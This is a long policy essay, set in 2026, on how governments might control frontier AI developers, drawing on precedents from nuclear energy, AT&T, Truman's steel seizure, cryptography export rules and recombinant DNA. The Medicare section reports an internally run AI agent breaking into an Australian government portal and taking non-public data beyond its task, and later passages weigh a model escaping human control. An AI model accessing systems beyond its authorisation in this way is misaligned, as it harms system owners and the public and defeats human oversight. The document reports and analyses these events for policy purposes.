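Ministers had also begun to seek legal powers. In mid-October they added a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as hospitals and utilities. Smith (2026) explains in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* how the clause could apply to an American company. If a British energy supplier used a model, the developer might count as a critical supplier. Officials could then inspect the developer, require tests and punish a refusal. This would be a significant power over companies abroad, but a dangerous model might escape it if it had no such customer in Britain.

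Smith objects that Parliament had almost no time to debate the clause and that Britain is too dependent on AI companies' models to risk annoying them. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Stricter regulation may have caused the gap between the British and EU figures. But a frontier AI statute can't have caused the delays in Britain, because Britain didn't have one.

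Her point about dependence is harder to answer, because a government that threatens to shut out a foreign model has to be prepared to do without it. Ministers share her concern. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), AI minister Kanishka Narayan said Britain could not "rely entirely on technology built overseas".

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July, gave AI little attention at first. He changed course after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a letter from the institute, according to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. He has promised to push for major safeguards before he hosts the G20 summit in November 2027.

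### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent hacked into the Australian government's statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from a health agency. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.

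Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament:

- **By 12 August**, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach during a review of billions of past agent runs.
- **On 10 September**, OpenAI emailed a public address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, uses for security tips.
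- **On 11 September**, almost 36 hours later, the agency's staff noticed the email.
- **On 15 September**, they confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability.
- **Nine days after the email**, the news reached the prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand the facts before telling anyone, but had learned that it was better to report partial information. Altman declined to appear (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). Kwon accepted that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach itself. OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and the company had by then warned more than 100 organisations worldwide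 about similar incidents (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

Twelve weeks passed between the break-in and the email. A strict reporting law would have shortened that by about a month, because OpenAI did not know what its agent had done for roughly the first eight weeks. To catch such an incident sooner, a developer has to monitor its agents while they run.

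The police have not opened a criminal investigation and say they have received no formal report of a crime. On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review. One is that the government consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply to a company that did not take reasonable steps to stop its model from doing harm (Mayger (2026), in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*). Under such an offence, it would not matter whether anyone intended the break-in.

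Albanese also promised a regulator and binding duties for every frontier developer operating in Australia. They would have to control serious risks, give independent evaluators access and report incidents quickly. But Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement included no draft law, threshold or start date. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

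The Australian government had been moving towards legislation before it knew about the breach. In July Albanese announced an Office of AI in his own department to draft national standards, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. A Greens senator, David Shoebridge, complained to SBS that the office would have no statutory powers. The November plan partly addresses his complaint, but until parliament passes it Australia can compel very little from a developer in San Francisco. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that officials also hope companies will train models in Australia, because they think this would give the government more "access and influence". This hope may conflict with the regulation, since a country competing for data centres has a reason to keep its rules light.

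### How China supervises developers

China has its own frontier developers, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which is also an organ of the Communist Party. Under rules from 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people.

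Under official guidance from 2024, the developer prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from subversion of state power to discrimination and copyright violations. Testers check a sample of the answers, and at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions it should not answer. A national standard based on this guidance took effect in November 2025.

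Chinese officials can therefore block a chatbot's release, which no American agency can do under a general rule. But the tests mostly examine a model's answers and would reveal little about whether an agent might break out of its test environment. The 2023 rules also do not cover models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China.

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chips that might let an outsider track or disable them. Nvidia denied that the chips had any. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in effect since January 2026, commits the state to monitor AI risks more closely but sets no specific duties for frontier developers.

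Nvidia had to answer because it wanted to sell chips in China. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so the regulator has much less leverage over them. It can have a foreign service blocked, and the amended law lets the authorities freeze the assets of foreign organisations that seriously endanger China's cybersecurity. This power might apply if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese ministry's systems. Beijing would have to rely on its dialogue with Washington for information about an American model.

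### Extinction in law and in speeches

The Chinese government has described the danger most plainly. Version 2.0 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a standards committee published in September 2025, warns against a loss of control that could threaten human survival. But the framework is guidance, and the rules Chinese developers must follow before launching a chatbot contain no such warning.

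In Britain, the Cabinet Office said the Cyber Bill might address "AI loss of control risk", but the bill's stated purpose was to protect essential services. Narayan told developers not to release a system whose risks they could not control, but for now this is only a request. The Australian proposals refer to "serious risks", and Albanese called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor.

The EU comes closest to having binding law on catastrophic AI risk. The AI Act's preamble refers to weapons of mass destruction and to problems of human control over AI, though the Act does not mention extinction. The code of practice requires every signatory with a systemic-risk model to assess four dangers, one of which is that people lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so the Commission could argue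 that a small chance of an enormous disaster justifies action. An American court was sceptical when the FTC made that argument against LabMD. To order safeguards on that ground, the Commission would still need an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a particular model, which a general forecast like Hinton's would not provide.

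## Nuclear energy: the precedent for a state monopoly

No government has yet taken ownership of a frontier AI developer or its models. The United States went that far with nuclear energy in 1946, when Congress made the federal government the owner of all the material that can fuel an atomic bomb and of nearly every plant that could produce it. People who propose a "Manhattan Project" for AI borrow the name of the wartime programme that built the bomb, but the legal monopoly came a year after the war.

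### Why the state was in charge from the start

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus and releases energy. The split also frees more neutrons, which can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. Hahn published almost immediately, and physicists in several countries soon saw that fission might be used to make a bomb.

Scientists took the idea to governments. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and gave his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret (Ord, 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*). In 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt. The American programme made little progress under a slow committee for the next three years, spending about $15 million, and then spent $1.8 billion in the three years after that.

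Most of that money went into factories. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, which the simplest kind of bomb needs, and separating it took about 60% of the budget. The alternative was plutonium, which the project made from uranium in reactors. No company would have paid for such plants itself, because the methods might not work and the product had no civilian buyers. The scientists in charge lacked the expertise for large construction projects, so Roosevelt brought in the army in June 1942 (Anders 1988, *The President and the Atomic Bomb*). General Leslie Groves took over the project that September.

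Companies and universities gave the army their expertise and did much of the work, but the government kept ownership of the plants and the bomb. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington state, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos.

Groves hid the project even from most of the government. Harry Truman knew almost nothing about it when he became president in April 1945, and by then the project had so much momentum that Groves later described Truman's role as "noninterference". The secrecy worked less well against the Soviet Union, whose informants included Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project.

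### Public ownership and secrets from birth

After the war, Congress had to decide who would take over the Manhattan Project. An early bill stalled in the Senate because some of its provisions seemed to give the military an indirect way to keep its influence, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

Congress instead passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put a five-member civilian commission in charge. The president appointed the members with the Senate's consent. The army and navy could object to the commission's decisions, but the president made the final decision. The commission could make bombs only with his express consent, which he had to renew at least once a year.

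Suppose that in 1947 a chemist uses library books to work out a cheaper way to make plutonium, and makes a little in a privately funded laboratory. The Act has several consequences for her:

- The plutonium belongs to the commission, which must compensate her for it.
- Only the commission may own a plant big enough to supply a bomb. She could run one as a contractor, under frequent inspection.
- She must report her method to the commission, and she cannot patent it if it is useful only for making such material.
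- Her method is "restricted data". This category covers all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using it to generate power, unless the commission has cleared the data for publication.

If she described the method to a foreign colleague with reason to believe it would help his country, she could go to prison for ten years. If she meant to injure the United States, a court could sentence her to death on the jury's recommendation.

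Restricted data is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government, so lawyers call it "born secret". Most government secrets become secret only when an official classifies them. An earlier version of the bill called for releasing information "with the utmost liberality", according to Wikipedia's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Congress chose to restrict it instead, in the months after news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada.

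Civilian control therefore did not mean openness, and it weakened with time. Under Truman the commission kept almost all the bombs, but from Eisenhower's presidency onwards the armed forces held nearly all of them, though they still needed presidential authority to use one (The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*).

### Why Congress let companies in

The 1946 Act allowed the commission to license civilian uses of nuclear energy, but not uses that produced fissile material. A uranium power reactor always produces some plutonium, so no company could own a nuclear power station.

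By 1954 the state monopoly was hard to defend. The Soviet Union had tested its own bomb in 1949, so the monopoly no longer protected a secret that only the United States held. Britain and the Soviet Union were also building power reactors, and President Eisenhower wanted an American nuclear power industry. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let companies build and own reactors under licence and gave them access to the restricted data they needed.

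The government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964. The companies feared that one accident could bankrupt them, so in 1957 Congress limited their liability and allowed public money to cover part of the damage. That policy remains in the U.S. Code.

The commission now had to promote the industry and regulate it. Congress decided that one agency should not do both, and abolished the commission in 1974.

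### The magazine and the hydrogen bomb

The 1954 Act kept the rules on restricted data, and in 1979 the government used them to try to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article by Howard Morland. Morland, a freelance writer without a security clearance, had worked out from unclassified sources roughly how a hydrogen bomb works. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Robert Warren blocked publication temporarily and then issued a preliminary injunction.

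Warren reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would infringe its First Amendment rights, but wrongly letting it publish "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all" (Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"*). He had a firmer basis for this reasoning than the FTC had in the LabMD case, because Congress had already recognized the danger of nuclear secrets in a statute.

The magazine asked the U.S. District Court to reconsider, arguing that the article's three key concepts were already public. Scientists who supported the magazine thought many competent colleagues could work out the "secret" from public sources, according to *The United States vs. The Progressive*. Warren refused. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing much the same information, and the government dropped its case. *The Progressive* ran the article in November, as the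 First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc* recounts.

The ban had lasted six months and nineteen days (*The H-Bomb Case*). It delayed the article but drew far more attention to it. No appeals court ruled on whether the government may declare a private citizen's own ideas secret, so the question is still open.

The leak did little obvious harm, mainly because plutonium was still controlled and a reader who understood the article had none. Someone who stole a frontier model's weights would face a much smaller obstacle, because the weights are the finished product and the thief would need only computers to run them.

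### The plan for a world monopoly

American officials knew that other countries would eventually build the bomb. In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who later chaired the commission, proposed international control. According to Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), the committee thought inspections alone would not be enough, so an international authority should take over the world's uranium and thorium, from the mines onwards. Any national uranium mine would then break the rules, so inspectors would not have to guess whether it was for power or for bombs.

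Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a version of the plan. On 14 June, Baruch told the United Nations that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). He added penalties for violations, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

The Soviet Union instead wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. It also objected to intrusive inspections and to losing its veto. The talks dragged on until the Soviet test of 1949 ended any real chance of a single world authority. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, has much weaker powers.

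Each side was asking the other to take the first risk. The Americans also had little to offer, because Soviet spies had already obtained many of their secrets. During the war, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had suggested bringing the Soviets in as partners before the bomb was finished, but Winston Churchill blocked the idea. Ord thinks the Americans would have lost little by trying it, though he is judging with hindsight. The 1946 Act is also unlikely to have reassured the Soviets. Truman signed it seven weeks after Baruch's speech, and it banned exchanging nuclear information with other countries, even for industrial use, until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked.

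Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, still find some encouragement in the episode, because a proposal that would normally seem naive became official American policy. But that happened only after two cities had been destroyed. In an extract in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, Zaidi and Dafoe warn that a future technology may not cause such visible harm before governments have to act.

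### Setting fire to the sky

The Manhattan Project also had to consider whether its work could kill everyone. In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer and Edward Teller led a group studying a hydrogen bomb. Teller noticed that an atomic explosion would be hotter than any earlier event on Earth. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and if that released enough energy to fuse more nitrogen, the reaction could spread across the planet. There was a similar worry about hydrogen in the oceans.

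Oppenheimer told his superior, Arthur Compton, that a bomb might ignite the air. Compton later said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run such a risk (Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*). Further calculations soon convinced the group, including Teller, that the air would not burn. Hans Bethe, who worked on the problem, called the idea "absolute nonsense" in a 1991 interview with Horgan (*Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*).

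Nautilus also cites a 1959 magazine article in which the novelist Pearl Buck wrote that Compton would proceed only if the chance of disaster was below three in a million. The lower end of Hinton's estimate for AI, 10%, is more than 30,000 times higher. Buck's figure is second-hand and dates from long after the war. Still, physicists could calculate the risk from burning nitrogen, and nobody knows how to do that for AI.

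The best-known calculation is in a report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, dated 14 August 1946, 13 months after the Trinity test, the first atomic explosion. The historian Alex Wellerstein, who writes the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, is not sure that it uses the same reasoning as the wartime work.

The report compares the energy that fusing nitrogen would add to a mass of hot air with the energy that the air would lose as radiation. If the losses are always greater, the reaction dies out. The three scientists deliberately overestimated how readily nitrogen reacts, and the losses were still greater at every temperature. The margin was smallest at around 100 billion degrees, where losses were about 1.6 times gains. But no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature, and a further kind of energy loss would stop the reaction anyway.

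They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but admitted a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way. They called for more work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Teller had written in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, when the scientists were extrapolating further from known facts. In 1979 two American weapons scientists ruled out ignition of the air or oceans under any circumstances.

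It is less clear who outside the project knew before Trinity that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, certainly knew. The flash lasted so long that he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire. Anders traces the documents that Roosevelt and Truman saw before the test, and mentions no warning about ignition. According to a reader's comment on Wellerstein's blog, Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear-war planner, also found no evidence that the scientists had ever told the civilian authorities. But Groves preferred to give instructions orally, so a warning may have left no written record. Time reported that Bethe told a Senate committee after the war that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely".

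Hitler apparently did hear of a similar danger. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not say for certain that a chain reaction would stay under control. Hitler sometimes joked about scientists setting the globe on fire.

Ord credits the Americans with taking the problem seriously but objects that secrecy prevented outside review and that the people checking the calculations wanted the bomb to work. In 1954, American scientists wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would add nothing to a hydrogen bomb's explosion, and the test was three times as powerful as predicted. The ignition calculation had a deliberate safety margin, so the comparison is not exact. Still, a second team with orders to find mistakes would have been an easy precaution, and state ownership did not provide one.

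### Where the analogy breaks down

By the end of the war, the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore. Officials can weigh uranium, guard it and notice when some is missing, but a trained model is a file that a thief can copy without removing the original.

Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium, since a developer needs a great many of them to train a frontier model. But chip controls do little about a model that someone has already trained and copied. The number of chips needed may also fall. *Reflections on Making the Atomic Bomb* predicts that researchers will find far more efficient training methods. Uranium enrichment improved in a similar way after the war, when small teams developed centrifuges about 50 times as efficient as other separation methods.

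The 1946 Act was also easier to pass because there was hardly any nuclear industry to nationalise. Congress mostly moved government property from the army to the commission. Today private investors own the leading AI developers, and the government would owe them compensation if it took the companies over. The developers also don't need the state's money the way the bomb's inventors did. The Manhattan Project's $1.8 billion would be roughly $30 billion today, and Anthropic raised more than twice as much when it went public.

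The government could instead own the most powerful models and pay the developers to run them, as it paid DuPont to run Hanford. But DuPont had plenty of other products to sell, whereas Anthropic would be handing over its main business.

The bomb was only a weapon, and the government was its only customer, so Congress could hold back civilian nuclear power for eight years without taking anything away from the public. The same AI model can write a company's payroll software and look for flaws in a hospital's network. When the Commerce Department tried to keep two Claude models from foreigners in June 2026, American customers lost access to them too. Congress could let civilians keep the safer models, but it would need a way to identify them. In 1946 it could draw the line at enough fissile material for a bomb, but computing power is a much rougher guide to what an AI model can do.

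In 2022 Ord hoped that newer technologies would avoid an arms race like the bomb's because they were not weapons. That hope looks weaker now that the Pentagon has used Claude in a war and Trump describes AI as a contest with China. The nuclear monopoly kept the bomb out of private hands but did not prevent an arms race. The American stockpile grew from a handful of bombs in 1946 to more than 30,000 by the mid-1960s.

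## Telephones, steel, cryptography and genetic engineering: partial and failed control

Congress gave the state a near-total monopoly over nuclear energy in 1946, when hardly anyone else had a stake in it. Telephones, steel, cryptography and genetic engineering were mostly in the hands of companies and universities when the question of government control arose, and the results were much more mixed.

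### The Pentagon and the telephone monopoly

For most of the twentieth century AT&T ran nearly all of the American telephone network. It also owned Western Electric, which made the equipment, and Bell Laboratories, which did the research. In January 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T under the Sherman Act and asked a court to separate Western Electric from the rest of the company.

The armed forces needed AT&T for weapons work as well as telephone lines. In 1949, at President Truman's request, its subsidiary Western Electric took over the management of Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, without a fee. In 1952 the president of Bell Laboratories asked Defense Secretary Robert Lovett for help with the government's antitrust lawsuit against the company. Lovett asked the attorney general to postpone the case, but the attorney general refused. Judge Harold Greene, who later tried a second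 case against AT&T, recounts this history in his August 1982 opinion in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co*. He cites a congressional finding that nobody at the Defense Department had checked independently whether a trial would interfere with defence work.

The Eisenhower administration was more receptive. In the summer of 1953 the Defense Department asked AT&T for a memorandum explaining why the department should want the case to end. AT&T drafted one that looked as if the department had written it. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson then signed an almost identical letter to the attorney general, which said that splitting off Western Electric would "be contrary to the vital interests of the Nation".

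The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court approves and can enforce. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license its patents and stay out of businesses other than regulated communications. Wilson's letter was probably not decisive by itself. The Federal Communications Commission had also said it did not consider separation essential, and according to an AT&T lawyer's memorandum, the attorney general said in June 1953 that "a way ought to be found to get rid of the case".

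The Justice Department sued again in 1974, and this time it also wanted to separate AT&T's local telephone companies from its long-distance network. The trial began in January 1981, five days before Ronald Reagan became president. His defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, warned the Justice Department that command of America's strategic weapons depended on AT&T's network, and in April Weinberger's deputy asked the department to drop the suit. William Baxter, the head of the Antitrust Division, told reporters that he did not intend to "fold up [his] tent and go away", according to *AT&T Aftermath of Antitrust* (Bolling, 1983), a history by an army colonel.

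A Defense Department study that June argued that one company could plan the whole network and restore it after an attack, whereas separate companies would have little reason to plan together. The department did not think contracts could make up for that. The study predicted that a break-up would have "a serious short-term effect, and a lethal long-term effect".

AT&T's lawyers offered the study as evidence against the government's case. Greene held a hearing on its origins. In *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co* (1981), he found that the Defense Department had relied almost entirely on AT&T for the technical parts and that nobody at the agency responsible seemed able to verify them. He admitted the study because the department had held the same opinion since at least 1956, but gave it less weight than he would have given an independent study. He also criticised the department's staff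 for cooperating directly with a company the government was suing.

A task force from several cabinet departments urged Reagan to have the case dropped, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*. Reagan left the decision to Baxter. In the settlement of January 1982, AT&T agreed to give up its 22 local companies but kept Western Electric and Bell Laboratories and gained the right to sell computers. The Pentagon got a clause requiring the local companies to provide a single point of contact for national security and emergencies. Bolling points out that the proposed decree did not define the contact point's authority.

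The break-up took effect on 1 January 1984. The Pentagon had made much the same objection twice but got its way only once. The main difference was that in 1981 the official in charge of the case was determined to pursue it. No statute specified whether defence or competition should come first, so the outcome depended on who held which office.

A similar conflict could arise over AI if the military came to depend on one developer. The Pentagon's 2026 agreements with eight suppliers make this less likely, because it would have less reason to shield any one of them from an antitrust case. Its dependence on developers' technical knowledge is harder to avoid. Officials who cannot test a developer's claims about its own models would be in the same position as the lawyers who wrote the 1981 study.

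### Truman and the steel mills

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike over pay. On 8 April Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies' managers stayed in their jobs but now answered to Sawyer.

Truman could have used the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947, which lets a president ask a court to delay a strike for up to 80 days. But he disliked the Act, which Congress had passed over his veto, and the union had already postponed its strike for more than 80 days. His order relied on the Constitution, the laws of the United States and his position as commander-in-chief. In court, however, the Justice Department claimed an inherent emergency power that needed no statute and that judges could not control, as Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*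 explains.

The Supreme Court ruled against Truman's seizure of the steel mills on 2 June by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer* (1952) found no law that authorised the seizure and noted that Congress had declined to allow such seizures when it debated the 1947 Taft-Hartley Act. The opinion also held that the president could not use his power as commander-in-chief to take private property to prevent a strike at home. "This is a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities," Black wrote. The government returned the mills, and the workers went on strike for 53 days.

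Lawyers now rely less on Black's opinion than on a separate one by Justice Robert Jackson. Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, divided presidential actions into three categories:

- **With authority from Congress.** The president's power is at its greatest because he has his own powers and any that Congress can delegate to him.
- **Where Congress is silent.** Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend on events as much as on legal theory.
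- **Against the will of Congress.** The president's power is at its weakest. He can win only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot take away.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category because Congress had passed several laws on seizing property and Truman had followed none of them.

Suppose a president fears that a new model at Ash, an imaginary AI developer, is about to escape human control. He sends officials to take over the company's data centres and model weights.

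If Congress has passed an act letting the president do this once a panel of scientists certifies the danger, he has the strongest possible case. Ash could demand compensation or argue that the panel had not followed the act, but would struggle to show that the president lacked authority.

An older law, from 1948, lets the president order goods for the armed forces and take possession of a plant that refuses to supply them. The law covers "articles or materials", which probably don't include a model. Even if they did, the president could use the law to obtain a model for the military but not to stop Ash from building one.

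Without an act, the two sides would argue about what Congress's silence means. The president's lawyers would say that Congress has never dealt with runaway AI, so the case falls in the zone of twilight and the emergency should count in his favour. Ash would reply that the Defense Production Act originally let the president requisition property, and that Congress allowed this power to lapse in 1953. The lapse is some evidence that Congress does not want presidents to have that power, but the lawmakers of 1953 were thinking about the Korean War.

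Black would have rejected the seizure either way. But Fisher notes in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that only Black and Justice William Douglas insisted on specific authority in the Constitution or a statute. The other four justices in the majority left more room for emergencies, so a president with strong evidence of an immediate danger might win.

The president's position would be weakest if Congress had already chosen a milder remedy. Suppose a statute lets officials suspend a model for 14 days and then requires a hearing, but the president skips the hearing and takes over the company. He would have to show that his power as commander-in-chief overrides the statute. That claim might be plausible if Ash's model were attacking military networks at that moment, but much less so if he only feared an attack.

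Even a victory in court might come too late for Ash. Truman held the mills for most of the eight weeks before the Supreme Court ruled, and the companies then recovered them in working order. In eight weeks, officials could copy Ash's model many times. A judge could order them to delete the copies, but Ash would have trouble checking that they had.

### Cryptography from secrecy orders to open export

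Strong encryption makes foreign communications much harder for the National Security Agency (NSA) to read. Governments did most of the serious work on codes until the 1970s, when university researchers began publishing powerful methods. Over the next two decades, American officials tried four ways to limit the spread of those methods.

The US government's attempts to control cryptography started with secrecy orders. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can forbid an inventor to disclose an invention if a defence agency believes that publication would harm national security. In 1978 it issued such orders to George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin who had designed an encryption device, and to a group in Seattle that had invented a voice scrambler. Both orders caused a public outcry, and the government withdrew them within months. Secrecy orders also couldn't stop researchers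 who published without applying for a patent.

The NSA then asked for cooperation. In 1981 a study group that included university representatives recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers on cryptography to the agency before publication, though authors could ignore its objections. In 1989 Xerox agreed to the NSA's request not to publish a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle. As with the hydrogen-bomb article, a single person outside the arrangement defeated it. A reviewer gave a copy of the paper to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

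In April 1993 the Clinton administration tried to shape the market with the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let investigators decrypt them. Suppose Ann calls Ben and both telephones contain the chip. The chips encrypt the call with a temporary key. Ann's chip also transmits that temporary key, encrypted with a permanent key unique to her chip. Two government agencies each hold half of the permanent key. An investigator with legal authority for a wiretap can obtain both halves, decrypt the temporary key and listen to the call.

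No law required anyone to use the chip, but officials hoped that government purchases and easier export licences would make it standard. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at Bell Laboratories, found that users could forge the block of data. The chip checked the block with a code that had only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could try random blocks until the chip accepted one, giving the user strong encryption that investigators could not unlock. The chip sold poorly outside the government, and foreign buyers had little reason to want a telephone that the American government could tap.

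Export control lasted longest. In the early 1990s companies could easily export mass-market encryption software only if its keys were short, usually 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each additional bit doubles that number. In 1995 a French student took eight days to break a message encrypted by the export version of Netscape's web browser. Customers in America could buy a version with 128-bit keys, which would have taken him about 3 × 10^26 times as long to break.

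The rules also applied to academic work. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence even for the paper describing it. He sued in 1995. The next year President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department. Its regulations exempted printed books containing encryption code but treated posting the same code online as an export if foreigners could reach it.

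In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Fletcher (1999) reasoned that the First Amendment protects source code because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. The court held that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, a restriction on speech before publication, because it gave officials unlimited discretion, set no deadline once an application reached the president and allowed no appeal to a court.

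The ruling lost its status as a precedent in September, when the court withdrew it so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, according to Hug's (1999) order in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*. Before they could, the government changed the rules. From January 2000 companies could export most retail encryption products of any strength after one technical review, and programmers could post open-source code online if they notified the government. The court sent Bernstein's case back, and a judge dismissed it in 2003 after the government promised not to enforce some of the remaining rules, as McCullagh (2003) reported for CNET.

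The lawsuits added to the pressure on the government, but commerce probably mattered more. Banks and online shops needed strong encryption, foreign companies were ready to sell it, and anyone with the right training could write it. The controls may still have given the NSA some years in which many foreigners used weaker products. They also made companies cautious about complaining. Software vendors told the National Research Council in the 1990s that they were "effectively at the mercy of the export control regulators". Anthropic made a similar calculation in June 2026, when it negotiated with the Commerce Department instead of suing.

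Fletcher's objections about deadlines and appeals would also apply to the June 2026 order, because it rested on the same body of regulations. But a developer would have more trouble claiming that a model is speech, because nobody can read the billions of numbers in a model's weights and learn an idea from them, as a programmer can with source code. Officials can also restrict the chips needed to train AI, whereas a cryptographer needed only a computer and some mathematics.

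### The biologists' moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, producing recombinant DNA. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed that bacteria could copy such DNA as they multiplied. Some scientists worried that a laboratory might accidentally create a germ that spread cancer genes or resisted antibiotics. Paul Berg of Stanford had already postponed an experiment that would have put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

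In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking scientists worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, where they did not naturally have it. The other would put genes from animal viruses into bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows researchers complied.

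The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions that depended on the danger. For riskier experiments, scientists would use more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They ruled out a few experiments entirely. On the last evening, lawyers warned the participants that they could face ruinous lawsuits if someone got hurt, which seems to have helped persuade the doubters.

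The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976. It had no statutory power to regulate the experiments, so it made compliance a condition of its grants. Universities that ignored the guidelines could lose their funding, but the guidelines did not legally bind companies without grants.

Members of Congress introduced bills to extend the rules to industry, but none passed. Many scientists lobbied against the bills, partly because they had come to think they had overestimated the danger. The NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978 as the feared accidents failed to occur. The absence of accidents could mean that the precautions worked or that most of the experiments had been safe all along. The biologists could find out gradually how dangerous the experiments were, because they could test weakened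 bacteria in a sealed laboratory before trying anything riskier.

### Restraint among competitors

The arrangement came under strain as soon as there was money to be made. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976, less than two years after he signed the letter. It was soon racing university teams to make human insulin in bacteria. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a carrier for DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier, but the public learned about the original experiment only months later, from a journalist.

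The rules also affected the competitors unequally. A Harvard team had to take its work on the human gene to a high-security laboratory in England. Genentech made its gene from chemicals, so it could avoid the strictest precautions, and it won the race in 1978. This was not necessarily riskier, since Genentech knew exactly what its synthetic gene contained. But the case shows how much a competitor can gain from a method subject to lighter rules.

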